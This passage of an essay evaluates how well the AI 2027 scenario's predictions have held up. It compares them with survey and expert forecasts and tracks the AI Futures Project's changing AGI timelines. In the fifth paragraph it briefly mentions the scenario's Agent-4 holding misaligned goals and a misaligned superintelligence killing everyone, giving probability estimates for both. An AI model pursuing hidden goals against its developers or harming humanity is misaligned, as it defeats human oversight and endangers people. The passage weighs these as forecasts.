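The objection goes too far in one respect. AI 2027's loop is already under way before January 2027, because Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026. If AI had given AI researchers no measurable help by the end of 2026, that would have seriously undermined the scenario before the second story began. The help that METR found is therefore evidence about both stories, while revenue, datacentre spending and most benchmark scores are mainly evidence about the first.

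Marcus makes a harsher version of the argument. He calls the scenario a house of improbable long shots and supposes that eight of them must all happen, each with a 5% chance. If they are independent, the chance of the whole story is 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion. But they aren't independent, because an AI that is excellent at research makes the next and better AI much more likely. Each step should therefore get the chance it has once the earlier steps have happened. If that chance is 50% a step, the whole story has a 0.4% chance, and at 80% it has a 17% chance. Marcus acknowledged that he assumed independence for simplicity, but his result depends mostly on that assumption, as did that of the reader who jumped to 92%.

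In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo how far the success of his 2021 scenario should move her towards believing him. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", he replied. AI 2027 has the easier task in one way, because it looks fewer years ahead. But the 2021 scenario only had to get right the path from programs that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, then to agents. AI 2027 adds large organisations of AI agents, models that never stop learning, new architectures and the intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo rightly accepted that each layer of speculation makes a story less likely.

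Kokotajlo and Collier disagreed more about where the odds should start. Collier said that the further a prediction departs from anything in history, the more sceptical she is, and that people at almost any time in the past would have been right to predict that they wouldn't live through an industrial revolution. Kokotajlo replied that people often misjudge which claims are improbable. He argued that economists who rule out growth above 10% a year are assuming a constant growth rate, when the rate has risen over the long run. Two people who start at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 4 can agree on every likelihood ratio and still hold very different odds at the end of 2026.

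Even a perfect early score would not make some of the later claims more likely, because no chapter about 2025 or 2026 tests them. One is that Agent-4 has the particular goals described in the story, which the race ending depends on. Lifland told Filan that he thought those goals were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. Another is that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, which he put below 50%.

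### Other forecasts for the same period

If most forecasters were wrong in the same direction, a forecast that avoided the error deserves credit. The 421 respondents to the 2025 AI Digest survey forecast some of the same measures as AI 2027, so the two can be compared directly. The table uses the medians and outcomes that Epoch AI published. The respondents answered a few months before AI 2027 came out, so AI 2027 was written with slightly more information.

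| Measure | Survey median for the end of 2025 | AI 2027 | Actual, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 85% by mid-2025 | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 85% in early 2026 | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 80% in early 2026 | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.3 in early 2026 | 1.13 |
| Annualized revenue | $16 billion for three companies | $18 billion for the leading one | $30.4 billion for the three; about $20 billion for OpenAI |

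AI 2027 did somewhat better overall than the survey's median respondent, mainly because its revenue forecast was about 10% too low, while the survey's was almost 50% too low. AI 2027 was closer on Cybench and OSWorld, and the survey was closer on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

The respondents were unusually bullish on AI. AI Digest found them mostly through X and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the 2025 forecasts of those who expected this by 2030 with those of respondents who expected it later, and found them about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did very slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

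This is the most direct evidence available on whether early accuracy shows who is right about the long run, and accuracy about 2025 did not. One likely reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. But 90% of the respondents expected such machines by 2040, so the survey hardly includes anyone who thinks like Narayanan and Kapoor.

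LEAP, a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, includes sceptics. Todd, who joined it in August 2025, reports that most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach 3 hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In his October 2026 review, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. That would be 33–100% of the pace they expected. AI 2027's 70–90% is in the upper part of that range, so Todd's high ranking of the scenario seems fair on speed.

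Todd also explains why his own early forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue or fall back, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the two. AI 2027 predicted that it would continue. That one correct prediction probably accounts for many of the scenario's hits, including the investment boom in the worked example. This shows good judgment on one important question, but a forecaster who had made the same prediction and expected AI research to stall in 2028 would have an equally good record today.

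The LEAP panel's forecasts have moved towards AI 2027's but remain far from them. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May, reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. But assuming that AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert still expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

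### How forecasters changed their minds

FutureSearch worked on AI 2027's timelines forecast in 2025 and gave the latest date for the superhuman coder, 2032. In April 2026, its reviewer found "an unnerving number of parallels" between the scenario and real events, especially in hacking and in Washington's fights with AI companies. He moved his date one year earlier, to 2031, which shortened the remaining wait from about six years to five.

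Such a small change looks reasonable. FutureSearch's reasons for a late date were research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government friction, and its author thought in 2026 that all three were still real. A dispute over a Pentagon contract strikingly matches the politics in AI 2027, but it hardly bears on when AI will write code better than the best engineers, and it adds to the friction. FutureSearch also admits that it is hard to measure how many of a story's details came true. People looking for parallels find hits more easily than misses.

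The AI Futures Project's AGI forecasts moved further, and in both directions. The table draws on the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). AGI here means an AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the project's next update.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
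|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Timelines lengthened in 2025 only partly because of events. Lifland attributes the July change in his forecast to corrections to the timelines model, some of which followed outside criticism, and to METR's finding that AI slowed developers down. He changed his forecast again in November because of early results from a new model. Kokotajlo said that month that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than the scenario.

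Several newspapers then reported that the authors had postponed their forecast, but exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with the new medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved by between two and three years. His most likely year had moved less, to around 2028 or 2029, and Lifland told Filan that Kokotajlo still gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Lifland attributed the long tail of later dates partly to computing power, which he expects to grow much more slowly in the 2030s.

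In April 2026 AI Futures Project brought its dates forward again. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group cited faster growth in time horizons and how useful and popular coding agents had become. It used the estimate that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace only as supporting evidence.

The project also gave some weight to respected AI company researchers who kept saying that automated AI research was close. Its reasoning followed Bayes' rule. If nobody at the companies thought an Automated Coder possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be evidence in favour. That evidence is slight because many other researchers expect an Automated Coder later.

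In AI Futures Project's August update, Lifland reviewed his original forecast for the superhuman coder. In April 2025 the team's model had pointed to December 2028, but he had chosen 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't foresee. By August he thought 2030 looked more accurate, and he again set his date later than the model's, though by a smaller margin. Three months later, he and his colleagues thought the superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. If they are right, his caution was a mistake both times.
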